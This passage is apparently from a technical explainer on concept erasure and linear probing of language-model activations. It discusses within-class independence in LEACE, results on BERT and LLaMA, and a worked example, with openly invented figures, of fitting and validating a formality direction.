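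He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this conflict. Suppose a score distinguishes good from bad service, and its average within each service class doesn't depend on food. Its overall averages for good and bad food must then differ, because the two groups contain different shares of reviews with good service. At ρ = 0.9, they differ by 0.8 times the gap between the score's averages for good and bad service. So unless the two labels are independent, a linear score that carries information about service can't be unrelated to food both overall and within each service class.

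For a concept direction, independence within each target class is the more useful requirement, because it still lets the score correlate with food insofar as good service and good food go together. He et al. propose a version of LEACE that aims for this. On chest X-rays, where the target was a collapsed lung and the nuisance was a chest tube, it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost, and it left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did. They tested only image models, but Klein's within-class erasure uses the same idea.

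The conflict may also explain a result in *LEACE*, where a classifier used BERT's activations to identify people's professions from their biographies. Erasing gender from the activations reduced the typical gap between how often the classifier recognized men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, and lowered its accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations brought the gap back up to 0.158. The erasure had equalized the average activations for men and women overall, but not within each profession.

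For the same reason, a large effect from erasing a concept doesn't prove that the model uses it. *LEACE* reports that erasing parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. But parts of speech correlate with word frequency, since words such as "the" and "of" are very common. Erasing part-of-speech information would also remove some information about frequency, and the comparison with random directions doesn't control for that.

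### A worked example: a direction for formality

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how formal a text is from a language model's activations. The figures in this example are invented.

The researcher first decides what counts as formality and what counts as a nuisance. Formal messages tend to be longer, more polite and more often about work. The researcher treats length, politeness and topic as nuisances. Contractions and rare words are harder to classify. "We're" is less formal than "we are" partly because of the contraction, so balancing contractions would remove part of the target. The researcher counts both features as part of formality and records that choice.

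Next, writers produce formal and informal versions of 600 messages, half about work and half about leisure. Each topic has equal numbers of short and long messages, and equal numbers of polite and blunt ones. The two versions of a message have the same content and degree of politeness and are about the same length. Both versions go into the same set, whether training, development or test.

The researcher then fits several directions at several layers, including some fitted after erasing topic within each formality class, and uses the development data to choose the best layer and settings for each method. A separate test set contains messages in which topic and formality disagree, such as formal messages about leisure and informal messages about work. For the edits, a writer either changes "the budget meeting" to "the beach party" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, or lengthens the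 message by adding a sentence in the same style.

| Direction | AUROC, all test messages | AUROC, disagreements | Shift when topic changes | Shift when length changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression, topic erased | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Placebo edits shift all three scores by about 0.03. The difference of means still responds to topic even though the examples are balanced, which suggests that the model represents formality and work in similar ways. The researcher chooses the third direction, accepts the small loss in AUROC, and checks that the shifts are small in typical size as well as on average. The researcher then finds that edits to politeness move the score by 0.22. Since politeness was already balanced, the researcher erases it within each class too, refits the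 probe, and repeats every test on new messages, where the politeness shift falls to 0.08.

The final claim should name the model, the layer and the kind of text. For example, "At layer 18 of this model, the score ranks English messages of 20 to 150 words by formality, and changing the topic, length or politeness moves the score by less than 10 percent of the gap between formal and informal messages." The claim doesn't extend to legal contracts, transcribed speech or other languages until someone has repeated the tests on them. To claim that the model uses the direction when it writes, the researcher would also have to steer the model with it and measure any change in the topic, length and politeness of the output.
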